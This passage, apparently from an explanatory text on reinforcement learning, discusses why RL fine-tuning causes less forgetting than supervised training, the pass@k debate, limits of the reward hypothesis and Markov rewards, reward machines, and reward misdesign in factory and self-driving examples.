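Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured forgetting by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and testing it on six unrelated benchmarks before and after. Since the results depend on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between accuracy on the new task and scores on the old benchmarks. With GRPO, the old scores barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With supervised fine-tuning, they fell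 substantially, especially after training on maths. Increasing the model size from 3 billion parameters to 7 or 14 billion left the trade-off unchanged for supervised fine-tuning on chemistry.

The best predictor of forgetting was how much training had changed the model's distribution of answers on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this change with the **KL divergence**. For answers drawn from one distribution, this is the average logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under that distribution to its probability under another. It is zero when the two distributions are the same.

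We can calculate it for the harmless squeal, where running the machine and oiling it are both right. The controller starts with probabilities of 0.5 for running, 0.3 for oiling and 0.2 for shutting down. Any policy that never shuts the machine down earns the full reward, but some of these policies are closer to the original than others. The last column is an average over actions drawn from the new policy.

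| New policy | Run | Oil | Shut down | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as before | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Always run | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always oil | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |

If an engineer labels every example "oil", supervised training pulls the policy toward the last row. All three rows earn the same reward for being right, so that reward doesn't push the policy that far. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that under idealized conditions, policy gradients lead to the perfect policy closest to the original, which here is the first row. Ordinary gradient steps don't quite meet those conditions. The average update calculated earlier for this case, (+0.10, +0.06, −0.16), raises running more than oiling, so the controller would drift from the first row toward the second. It would still end up closer to the original than a controller trained on the engineer's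 examples.

To test the idea more thoroughly, they trained a small image network to name any even digit when shown an even one and any odd digit when shown an odd one, then measured how much it forgot about recognizing clothes. Across training methods and settings, KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for various measures of how much the weights had changed. In the language models, it accounted for 71%.

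For the small network, they could also calculate which correct labels would change it the least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So a model can keep its old abilities without learning from a score, if someone can supply correct examples that change it little.

### Four ways to train

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that could explain the difference in forgetting. It uses on-policy data, which the current model produces itself, and it usually makes failed answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these by training the model on the chemistry questions with four methods:

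| Source of the answers | Learns from successes only | Learns from failures too |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Other models, fixed in advance | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

With rewards of 1 and 0, REINFORCE amounts to rejection sampling with a fresh sample at every step. SimPO trains a model to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones, both from a fixed collection. In the experiment, 1–0 REINFORCE preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. Forgetting therefore depended on where the answers came from, and learning from failures made little difference.

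In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) independently reached the same conclusion. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. Each cell below gives the change in accuracy on the trained task, then the average change on other tasks, including maths and safety tests, both in percentage points.

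| Model and method | Arithmetic | General knowledge | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | +25.5 / −36.4 | +11.1 / −38.5 | +25.2 / −27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE | +7.5 / +0.8 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +17.8 / −7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | +60.4 / +0.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised | +10.4 / −29.2 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +24.2 / −5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, REINFORCE | +11.9 / +0.1 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 |
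| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | +29.2 / +0.3 | +8.4 / −0.2 | +17.0 / −0.2 |

Models trained with REINFORCE usually learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little, so GRPO's way of computing advantages can't be what protects old abilities. GRPO often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing the penalty made little difference except for Llama models trained on instructions.

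Chen and colleagues also found that models still forgot a great deal when fine-tuned on correct answers they had written before training. When the models wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, they forgot little or nothing. This is useful in practice because generating answers once per pass takes less compute than generating them at every step.

Their results give less support to KL divergence as the explanation. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line accounts for only about 27% of the variation. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on general knowledge, using its own earlier answers produced a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points. Using another model's answers produced a larger divergence, 9.2, but a smaller loss, 11.9 points. The correlation may be weak partly because it combines different tasks, since divergences were below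 50 for general knowledge but reached more than 1,000 for arithmetic. Still, the evidence that on-policy data reduces forgetting is stronger than the evidence for why it does.

### A preference for one way of saying it

Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, propose how correct examples could cause forgetting. A teacher who is always right may still prefer one form of an answer, such as "4" over "four" or "The answer is 4". Supervised training teaches the model this preference, while a reward for correctness scores every form the same.

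Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions by picking the highest-scoring phrase. For one question, every "no" phrase scores 0.2 and every "yes" phrase scores 0, so the model correctly answers no. It then trains on a new task whose teacher tends to say "certainly" for yes. If this raises the score of "certainly" to 0.5 on the old question too, the model now answers yes, even though the new examples were all correct.

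Liang and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple classifier that picks one token. The classifier starts out having mastered an old task, with no style preferences. Under certain conditions, supervised training on a new task causes errors on the old one, while reinforcement learning causes none. The errors fade if training continues long enough with small steps. The proof assumes updates averaged over all possible prompts. In simulations of eight tasks in a row, the gap under such averaged updates disappeared when the teachers had no style preferences. Whether this mechanism explains much of the forgetting in language models is still unknown.

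### New abilities or greater reliability?

If a model learns only from its own answers, it may stay close to its starting point because it never sees anything it couldn't already write. To investigate this, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models using **pass@k**. This is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

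1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model can improve at k = 1 while getting worse at large k. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at one but unable to solve the other:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The untrained model scores higher from k = 7 onward. Training could plausibly cause this, because about 85% of groups of eight attempts at B would contain no success, while the updates for A keep changing weights that both problems depend on.

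Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and questions about images. In maths, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions trained with GRPO. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

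A base model could get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. It had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems from a grade-school maths set. Programs that pass a full test suite are also unlikely to be lucky guesses. On the AIME 2024 competition, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

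Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes models more reliable at what they can already do. By their measure, it leaves a lot of room for improvement even there, since all six reinforcement learning algorithms they compared left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 clearly outperformed its base model at every k they plotted. The stronger model's examples contained solutions that the smaller one would rarely or never have found. DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned partly through reinforcement learning, so this result compares learning from a stronger model with practising alone.

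One objection is that pass@k gives a lot of credit for rare successes. The random controller in the five-step changeover succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average, which gives it a pass@1024 of 63%. Few people would say that it can do a changeover, or that a controller trained to succeed most of the time had learned nothing new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually solve any problem. A base model that finds a sound proof within 1,024 attempts is clearly far more capable than a random typist, but turning a one-in-a-thousand success into a dependable one could still reasonably count as a new ability, and it matters to a user who can't check a thousand answers.

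Later work supports both sides. Morris and colleagues found that training just 13 numbers can noticeably improve a model's maths, which fits the view that most of the ability was already there. But *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training on a curriculum can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

Reinforcement learning can in principle add abilities when easier versions of a task lead up to one that the model would almost never solve by chance. In a longer changeover, with ten steps and four possible actions at each, a random controller would succeed about once in a million attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts, or pass@1024, would be about 0.1%. A controller that had learned the steps from last to first, as before, and got each one right 90% of the time would complete the whole changeover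 in 35% of attempts.

Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would have the same effect on language models, and suggest that models may need to interact with an environment over many turns. To show that a language model had gained an ability in their sense, its developers would need to find problems that it solves with sound reasoning and that its base model still fails after hundreds or thousands of attempts.

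## Can every goal be expressed as a reward?

It is hard to learn from a reward when success is rare or when it is unclear which actions led to it. But even an agent that could find the best policy for any reward might fail to serve its designer's goal, because there may be no reward that ranks policies the way the goal does.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the **reward hypothesis** in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives (quoted in Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*). If so, some reward corresponds to the goal "manage a factory efficiently", even if nobody has found it yet.

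### Is reward enough for intelligence?

People sometimes confuse Sutton's hypothesis with a later one he co-wrote. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that pursuing a single reward in a rich environment could produce most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel trying to avoid hunger, for example, has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals that might steal them. Their main example from computing is AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a board game, −1 for losing and nothing before the end. It discovered new openings in Go and learned to play safe when ahead, though its designers set no separate objective for either.

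The reward hypothesis is that every goal can be expressed as a reward, while Silver and colleagues make a claim about what an agent learns by pursuing a reward. Either could be true without the other. An agent rewarded for finding food could still learn language even if some other goals can't be expressed as rewards, and training on a reward might produce only narrow skills even if every goal can be.

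TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim about intelligence "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and says it comes with no specific evidence. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that maximising reward can't explain knowledge, perception or several other abilities on the list. The charge of vagueness is partly fair, because a designer can make almost any behaviour optimal by rewarding exactly that behaviour. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are making the stronger claim that the abilities arise from simple rewards that don't specify them. AlphaZero supports this for board games, but those come with a score and a program can easily play millions of them, so it is much weaker evidence about social intelligence.

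### The same supplier in both shifts

Some goals don't fit the usual kind of reward. Suppose a controller buys steel for a factory once for the day shift and once for the night shift, choosing supplier A or supplier B each time. The two steels don't mix well, so the goal is to use the same supplier for both shifts, whether that is A or B. The night shift follows the day shift whatever the controller buys.

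The controller's record of the situation contains only the current shift. A Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, therefore consists of four numbers: d_A and d_B for buying from A or B by day, and n_A and n_B for buying from them by night.

| Day, night | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | d_A + γn_A | Yes |
| B, B | d_B + γn_B | Yes |
| A, B | d_A + γn_B | No |
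| B, A | d_B + γn_A | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to d_A + d_B + γ(n_A + n_B), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable policies. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, their total would be higher too, so no choice of the four numbers works, whatever the discount factor.

A designer could still get acceptable behaviour in these circumstances by giving a reward of 1 for each purchase from A, but that reward would not express the goal. The controller would learn to buy from A twice, for a total reward of 2 (with γ = 1). Buying from B twice would bring 0, less than the 1 for mixing suppliers. If A stopped delivering at night, the controller would do best by buying from A by day and from B by night, which is what the manager wanted to avoid.

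This is a version of an example from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer, Alice, who wants to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward. Alice can define the task as a set of acceptable policies, each of which assigns one action to every situation. They prove that in some environments, no Markov reward can separate certain sets of acceptable policies from the rest. Another example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent may go north, south, east or west as long as it never changes direction.

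Whether a reward can express a goal also depends on whether the acceptable policies must all share the highest return or only have higher returns than the unacceptable ones. Suppose the goal is "buy from A at least once", so that only B, B is unacceptable. If the three acceptable policies have equal returns, the sums above imply that B, B has the same return. But a reward of 1 for each purchase from A gives them returns of 2, 1 and 1, against 0 for B, B. No reward can express the goal of using one supplier by either standard.

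Abel and colleagues also describe an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward for a small, fully known environment or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

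Their theorem covers only some environments. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates it as if it held for every finite environment, which is too strong. For example, if there is only one situation to act in, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others always expresses the goal.

### Recording the first choice

The designer can fix the factory's reward by including the daytime supplier in the situation at night. The controller then gets a reward of 1 for buying from the same supplier at night and 0 for switching, so buying twice from A or twice from B earns 1, and mixing them earns 0.

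The same method works for any goal that depends on what has happened so far, but the record may become very long. After 30 shifts with two suppliers, there are about a billion possible sequences of purchases, and an agent can't learn about each one separately. For this goal, though, the factory needs to record only whether it has bought from A alone, from B alone or from both.

When a language model answers a single prompt, the text it has written so far is already such a record. A verifier that scores the finished answer could reward the model for spelling a name the same way throughout, which is another version of the supplier problem.

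A complete record of one answer doesn't help when the goal concerns many separate answers. Suppose a developer wants a model to pick a number from 1 to 10, with each number equally likely. If one number has the highest reward, the model does best by always picking it, just as the controller did best by oiling every time when 60% of squeals needed oil. If all ten rewards are equal, every way of choosing is equally good. So no set of rewards makes choosing each number equally often the single best policy. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, study a broad class of goals about how often an agent takes each action in each situation, and show that no fixed reward for situations and actions can express them.

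### Preferences that a reward can represent

Bowling and colleagues ask exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is the sequence of observations and actions in an attempt. The preferences must also cover gambles, such as an even chance of either of two histories. A history can include what the designer observes, so the reward can depend on sales figures that the controller never sees.

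Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can represent a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four of them (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) come from the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth, temporal γ-indifference.

**Completeness** requires judging, for every pair of outcomes, either that one is better or that they are equally good. A manager would have to compare a month with 200 extra orders to a month with one fewer injury. Goals that combine aims with no common measure, such as "be productive and fair", break this axiom if the manager has no view about some of the trade-offs.

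**Transitivity** rules out circular preferences. If the manager prefers plan X to plan Y and plan Y to plan Z, they must prefer X to Z. The goal "do what most of the managers want" can break this axiom even when each manager is consistent. Suppose one manager ranks the plans X, Y, Z from best to worst, another Y, Z, X, and a third Z, X, Y. Two of the three then prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so no assignment of numbers to the plans can reproduce the majority's preferences.

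**Independence** says that if one outcome is better than another, it stays better when each is mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. A goal that includes a limit on an average can violate this. For example, the goal might be to ship as many orders as possible while keeping average emissions to at most 10 tonnes a day, where any plan within the limit is better than any plan over it.

| Daily plan | Orders | Emissions (tonnes) |
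|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 30 | 4 |
| Steady | 50 | 10 |
| Rush | 90 | 16 |

Steady is better than Rush because Rush exceeds the limit. But suppose each plan has an even chance of being replaced by Gentle. The gamble with Steady then averages 40 orders and 7 tonnes, while the gamble with Rush averages 60 orders and 10 tonnes. Both averages are within the limit, and the gamble with Rush ships more, so the preference reverses.

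Some ways of avoiding risk break independence too. Suppose the manager wants high but predictable output and scores a plan by its average number of orders minus the variance. A guaranteed 44 orders scores 44 and a guaranteed 40 scores 40, so 44 is better. A coin flip between the two has an average of 42 and a variance of 4, so it scores only 38. The manager would choose a guaranteed 40 over the coin flip, even though the coin flip never results in fewer than 40 orders.

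**Continuity** requires that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Under the emissions limit, Steady is better than Gentle, and Gentle is better than Rush. But even a 1% chance of Rush in place of Steady raises average emissions to 10.06 tonnes, which makes the gamble worse than Gentle. With no chance of Rush, the gamble is the same as Steady, which is better than Gentle. So no probability of Rush makes the gamble exactly as good as Gentle.

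Strict priorities such as "safety first" break continuity in the same way, since no number of extra orders can make up for any increase in the risk of injury. A large penalty can often give the same ranking in practice. Suppose a shift ships at most 100 orders, and any two policies with different risks of injury differ by at least one in a thousand. Then a penalty worth more than 100,000 orders per injury always ranks the safer one higher.

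With these four axioms, a designer can assign every history a utility, a number whose average ranks the gambles correctly. The reward for each event can then be how much it changes the utility of the history so far. That change may depend on everything that came before, so this isn't yet a Markov reward.

**Temporal γ-indifference** removes the dependence on the past. It requires that adding the same event to the start of two possible futures multiplies the difference between their utilities by a factor γ. Suppose a night with ten orders has a utility 6 higher than a night with four. If an hour of cleaning comes first, the difference must become γ × 6, or 5.4 when γ = 0.9. γ can be anything from 0 to 1 and can differ between events, but for a given event it must be the same for every pair of futures. The preferences therefore determine how much later rewards count, which fits the earlier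 point that the discount factor is part of the goal.

An earlier event can thus weaken or erase a preference between two futures, but can't reverse it. The supplier goal requires a reversal, because buying from A at night is better after a day with A and worse after a day with B. "Improve on last month" and "keep your promises" are similar, because how good an action is under these goals depends on what came before.

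Goals with diminishing returns also break this axiom. If the value of a shift is the square root of the number of orders it ships, the first order adds 1 and the hundredth adds only about 0.05. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that when a goal is a strictly increasing function of the return, a Markov reward can express it only if the function multiplies the return by a constant and adds a constant. In the shift example, adding the running total of orders to the state solves the problem.

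Extra memory fixes only failures of temporal γ-indifference. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. With a large enough penalty on variance, it does best to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. If the recorded situation includes the first reward, a designer can reward a total of 1, which gives the best policy in that environment. But preferring a guaranteed 40 orders to the coin flip still violates independence, no matter what is recorded about past events.

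### Give up the goal or the axiom?

Bowling and colleagues say what a goal must be like for the reward hypothesis to hold, rather than calling the hypothesis simply true or false. They treat limits on averages as falling outside that notion of a goal. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* uses much the same mathematics to conclude that the hypothesis is false. It argues that a hypothesis about all goals has to cover tasks with several objectives, aversion to risk or conditions on what is possible, because such tasks are natural and easy to describe. Tasks of the last kind, such as running the factory so that it could always switch back to its old product, concern what an agent could do rather than what it does.

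Which side is more convincing depends on the goal. A manager who saw that pursuing "average minus variance" meant turning down a coin flip with nothing to lose would probably want to change that goal. The emissions limit is harder to dismiss, because regulators do set limits on averages and factories try to meet them. The hypothesis therefore looks too strong as a claim about everything people mean by goals, although it may still cover most of the goals designers need.

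Adding a penalty for emissions to the reward doesn't solve the problem, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, explains in general terms. In the factory, the best plan within the limit is to use Rush and Gentle half the time each, for 60 orders and 10 tonnes. If the penalty is 5 orders per tonne, Rush scores 90 − 80 = 10 and Gentle scores 30 − 20 = 10. The even mixture also scores 10, but so does using Rush every day, which breaks the limit. At any other penalty, either Rush or Gentle alone scores higher than the mixture.

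The post suggests adjusting the penalty during training, raising it when the policy breaks the limit and lowering it when the policy stays within it. In the post's simulation of a similar problem with one situation and two actions, the policy settled on the right mixture when the penalty changed faster than the policy did. When the policy changed faster, it kept swinging between the two extremes. Ordinary training methods can therefore handle such a goal, though not with a single fixed reward.

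### Aims with no common measure

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an agent with conflicting aims should receive a separate reward for each. They were replying to Silver and colleagues, who had said that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues point out that weighted sums can't pick out every reasonable compromise.

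Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and quality. For any weights that add up to 1, at least one of the first two plans has a weighted score of 5 or more, while the balanced plan scores 4. A manager who doesn't want to sacrifice either speed or quality might still choose the balanced plan. This is a good objection to weighted sums, but not to single numbers in general, because scoring each plan by the lower of its two figures gives 0, 0 and 4.

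Separate numbers have a practical advantage even when a single one would be enough. An agent that has learned how its actions affect orders and emissions separately can adapt quickly when the factory's priorities change, while an agent that has seen only a combined total has to relearn much of this.

Incomparable aims raise a deeper problem, because there may be no correct way to combine them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values such as happiness and justice, which may have no common measure. Chang's example is that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. Using a reward means ranking such values anyway, because completeness requires every pair of options to be compared.

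One defence of using a single reward is that acting forces a trade-off anyway. The controller of an overheating machine must either keep it running and risk an injury or stop it and delay orders, and waiting amounts to keeping it running. If it stops the machine whenever the risk exceeds one in ten thousand, it has in effect decided how much delay to accept to avoid an injury. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a related point about animals with several drives, such as hunger and thirst. A fixed function can combine the drives into one number, and the state can include any circumstances that affect their importance.

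This defence shows that an agent can always behave as if its aims were comparable, but not that the goal itself contained the comparison. Suppose a manager can't decide between shipping 200 extra orders and preventing one injury. If the two were equally good, 201 orders would be better than preventing the injury, yet the manager may be just as undecided about 201. Whoever writes the reward has to settle both comparisons, and so adds a judgment that the manager hasn't made.

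The designer could add an action that hands such decisions to a person. The designer would still have to choose how much reward to subtract for each interruption, or the controller may ask about everything or nothing. A system with incomparable aims can therefore still be trained on a reward, but it will reflect choices that the original goal left open. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan don't want to abandon rewards, but they ask designers to notice what the axioms require and to consider other ways of describing goals.

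### Goals as formulas and programs

Some of these alternatives directly describe what should happen over time. Temporal logic adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so the goal of using one supplier all month can be written as "always A, or always B."

A **reward machine** turns such a description into rewards. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, define it as a device with a finite number of internal states. Events move it from one state to another, and each move can produce a reward. For the supplier goal it needs four states:

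| Current state | After buying from A | After buying from B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing bought | Only A | Only B |
| Only A | Only A | Both |
| Only B | Both | Only B |
| Both | Both | Both |

At the end of the month, the machine gives a reward of 1 if it is in "Only A" or "Only B" and 0 otherwise. If the agent can see the machine's state along with the ordinary situation, the reward is Markov again. This is the earlier repair in a form designers can write down for many tasks. According to Li and colleagues, reward machines can express any goal written in temporal logic over finite sequences.

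Something still has to detect the events. Li and colleagues train a classifier on a small set of labelled recordings to recognise basic facts, such as whether an agent has reached a red object, and then combine these facts into new tasks. In a grid world and a robot simulation, their agents carried out tasks that were not in the recordings. It would be easy to detect that steel came from supplier A, but much harder to detect that a customer is happy.

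Finite memory also limits which goals a reward can express. The goal "end with equal numbers of purchases from A and B" requires a count that could grow forever if purchases are unlimited. A computer program can keep such a count. Abel and Ho describe 2025 work by Davidson and colleagues that represents goals as programs that produce rewards. These programs can also refer to time and combine simpler goals.

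Reward machines and reward-producing programs still output numbers. As long as the agent maximises the expected sum of those numbers, its preferences satisfy the first four axioms, so neither can express the limit on average emissions. A designer can instead state the limit separately from the reward, or use one of the other formats that Abel and Ho list for strict priorities and attitudes to risk.

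Giving up Markov rewards can make a problem harder to solve, because they suit dynamic programming, which works out the value of each situation from the values of those that can follow it. Abel and Ho say strict priorities lack this advantage. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes eliminating the reward function because maximising reward makes an agent's plans hard to interpret. It adds that nobody knows how to break the value function of a game as large as Zelda into smaller parts when the only reward comes at the end. Both objections are about solving and understanding problems, which can be hard even when a reward expresses the goal perfectly.

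### What does a reward of 7 mean?

Abel and Ho argue that a reward number means nothing by itself. They compare reward numbers to a sentence's form (syntax) and the preferences they represent to its meaning (semantics). "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. Likewise, two reward functions can use different numbers to express the same preferences. One of their examples is potential-based shaping, described earlier, which changes individual rewards but not which policies are best.

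A small change to the rewards can also reverse the goal. Suppose the controller loses 1 point for every hour it takes to finish a job. Finishing in two hours earns −2 and finishing in five earns −5, so faster is better. Multiplying every reward by ten would not change that. But if the designer adds 2 points to each hour's reward, perhaps to make the scores positive, finishing in two hours earns +2 and finishing in five earns +5, so the controller does best by working slowly.

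A reward is easier to check by looking at the choices it implies than by looking at its numbers. If a factory's reward is 1 for each order shipped and −500 for each injury, a manager may have no opinion about whether −500 is right. But the reward implies that shipping 501 more orders would justify an injury, and the manager is much more likely to have an opinion about that.

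## How is an abstract goal turned into a score?

Suppose a factory can follow one of two weekly schedules. Schedule X ships 100 units, 10 of them late. Schedule Y ships 90 units, 2 of them late. The manager wants the factory to run "efficiently", but a controller needs a number to learn from. A simple choice is

reward = units shipped − w × late units

where w is the penalty for each late unit. X then scores 100 − 10w and Y scores 90 − 2w. X ships ten more units but has eight more late ones, so the two scores are equal when 8w = 10, or w = 1.25.

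| w | Score of X | Score of Y | Better schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 89 | X |
| 1 | 90 | 88 | X |
| 1.25 | 87.5 | 87.5 | Equal |
| 2 | 80 | 86 | Y |

The word "efficiently" does not determine w. Even two ordinary measures of punctuality rank X and Y differently. X delivers more units on time (90 against 88), but Y delivers a larger share of its units on time (about 98% against 90%). A manager could easily use either measure without noticing that this choice determines whether X or Y ranks higher.

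A **proxy** is a measurable quantity that a designer rewards in place of the goal itself. Some goals have no perfectly matching reward, and even when one exists, somebody has to find it. One way to choose w is to put everything in money, as *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes for self-driving cars. If each unit earns $40 and each late unit costs a $40 refund, then w = 1 and X is better. But suppose each late unit also has a one-in-twenty chance of losing a customer worth $1,000. That adds $50 to its cost on average, so w becomes 90/40 = 2.25 and Y is better. Somebody has to guess the value of a lost customer because, unlike the refund, it isn't in the accounts.

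### Time, limits and wear

The designer also has to choose how long a period to score. Suppose X leaves no time for maintenance, so its output falls by two units each week, while Y's output stays the same. With w = 1, X scores 90, 88 and 86 in its first three weeks and Y scores 88 every week. X is ahead after one week and after two, they are level at 264 points after three, and Y is ahead by 130 points after a 13-week quarter. A controller trained on two-week episodes would learn the wrong schedule for the quarter.

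Some requirements are limits that shouldn't be traded off against other goals. Suppose the factory's contract allows at most 5% of units to be late, a limit that X breaks and Y meets. As with the emissions limit, a penalty may not enforce this one. At w = 2, a schedule that shipped 200 units with 50 late would score 100 and beat both X and Y. The designer can instead have a separate program check each schedule before the factory uses it and reject any that breaks the limit. This works well if the schedule alone determines which units are late. If deliveries also depend on traffic, the designer must choose another number the manager didn't specify, which is how often the factory may break the limit.

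The formula also doesn't measure some outcomes. Suppose the factory can ship 100 units with 10 late either by running its machine gently or by running it so hard that it wears out twice as fast. The two plans score the same for every value of w. If the harder-running plan ships even one more unit on time, the controller will learn to prefer it. Knox and colleagues cite an earlier observation that omitting an outcome from a reward amounts to being indifferent to it. In their example, a car rewarded only for making progress may accelerate and brake so sharply that its passengers are miserable.

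The designer could add a penalty for wear, if a sensor can measure it, or score performance over a period long enough for the wear to reduce shipments. Doing both would count some of the damage twice. Knox and colleagues describe this mistake too, in a driving reward that penalizes both collisions and repair costs.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests a more cautious agent, which treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not a complete statement of it. Designers usually have particular situations in mind when they write a reward. If the factory's designer tuned the formula in a simulator where machines never wear out, the missing wear penalty is only weak evidence that the designer doesn't care about wear. On a real machine, an agent that reasoned this way would avoid plans that might be very bad under some plausible version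 of the goal. It would still need some measurement related to wear to be careful about wear.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

The factory's reward is a hand-written formula, usually the kind of score that takes the least computation. A program reads measurements, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up. Anyone can inspect the result. The formula mainly requires the designer's time, and studies of how designers spend that time are not very encouraging.

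Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode, so they had to write to the other nine papers' authors.

Knox and colleagues then compared the rewards with a judgment that almost everyone shares, that it is better for a car to stay parked than to drive well and crash halfway to its destination. They could calculate the returns for both imaginary trips in nine of the ten papers, and in seven of them the crash had the higher return. This mistake is easy to make. If a car earns 1 point per meter and loses 100 for a collision, crashing after 500 meters earns 400 points and staying parked earns none.

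The remaining two rewards got this comparison right but did badly on a stricter one. Let p be the chance that a trip succeeds rather than ending in the crash. Driving is exactly as good as staying parked when

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

where G is the return. Solving for p gives the crash rate that the reward would tolerate. Suppose a successful 10 km trip earns 100 and staying parked earns 0. For the car to stay parked unless it can drive a million kilometers per crash, it must succeed on about 99,999 trips out of 100,000, so a crash has to bring the return down to about −10 million.

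None of the nine rewards required driving more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate. The strictest of them would have accepted crashes about 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where they say real-world standards shouldn't apply.)

Mild penalties have a practical purpose, because a car that loses millions of points whenever it crashes may learn early in training never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that researchers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. This is a good answer for a reward meant to define acceptable driving. Some of the researchers may only have wanted a reward that would get a simulated car moving, but readers of their papers could not always tell.

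Part of the difficulty is that many of the rewards described how to drive instead of what driving should achieve. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used this kind of reward shaping, such as rewards for staying near the center of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. But a lane-change penalty also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. The researchers studied eight of the 13 papers closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true objective or showed that the shaping left the best policy unchanged, as potential-based shaping does.

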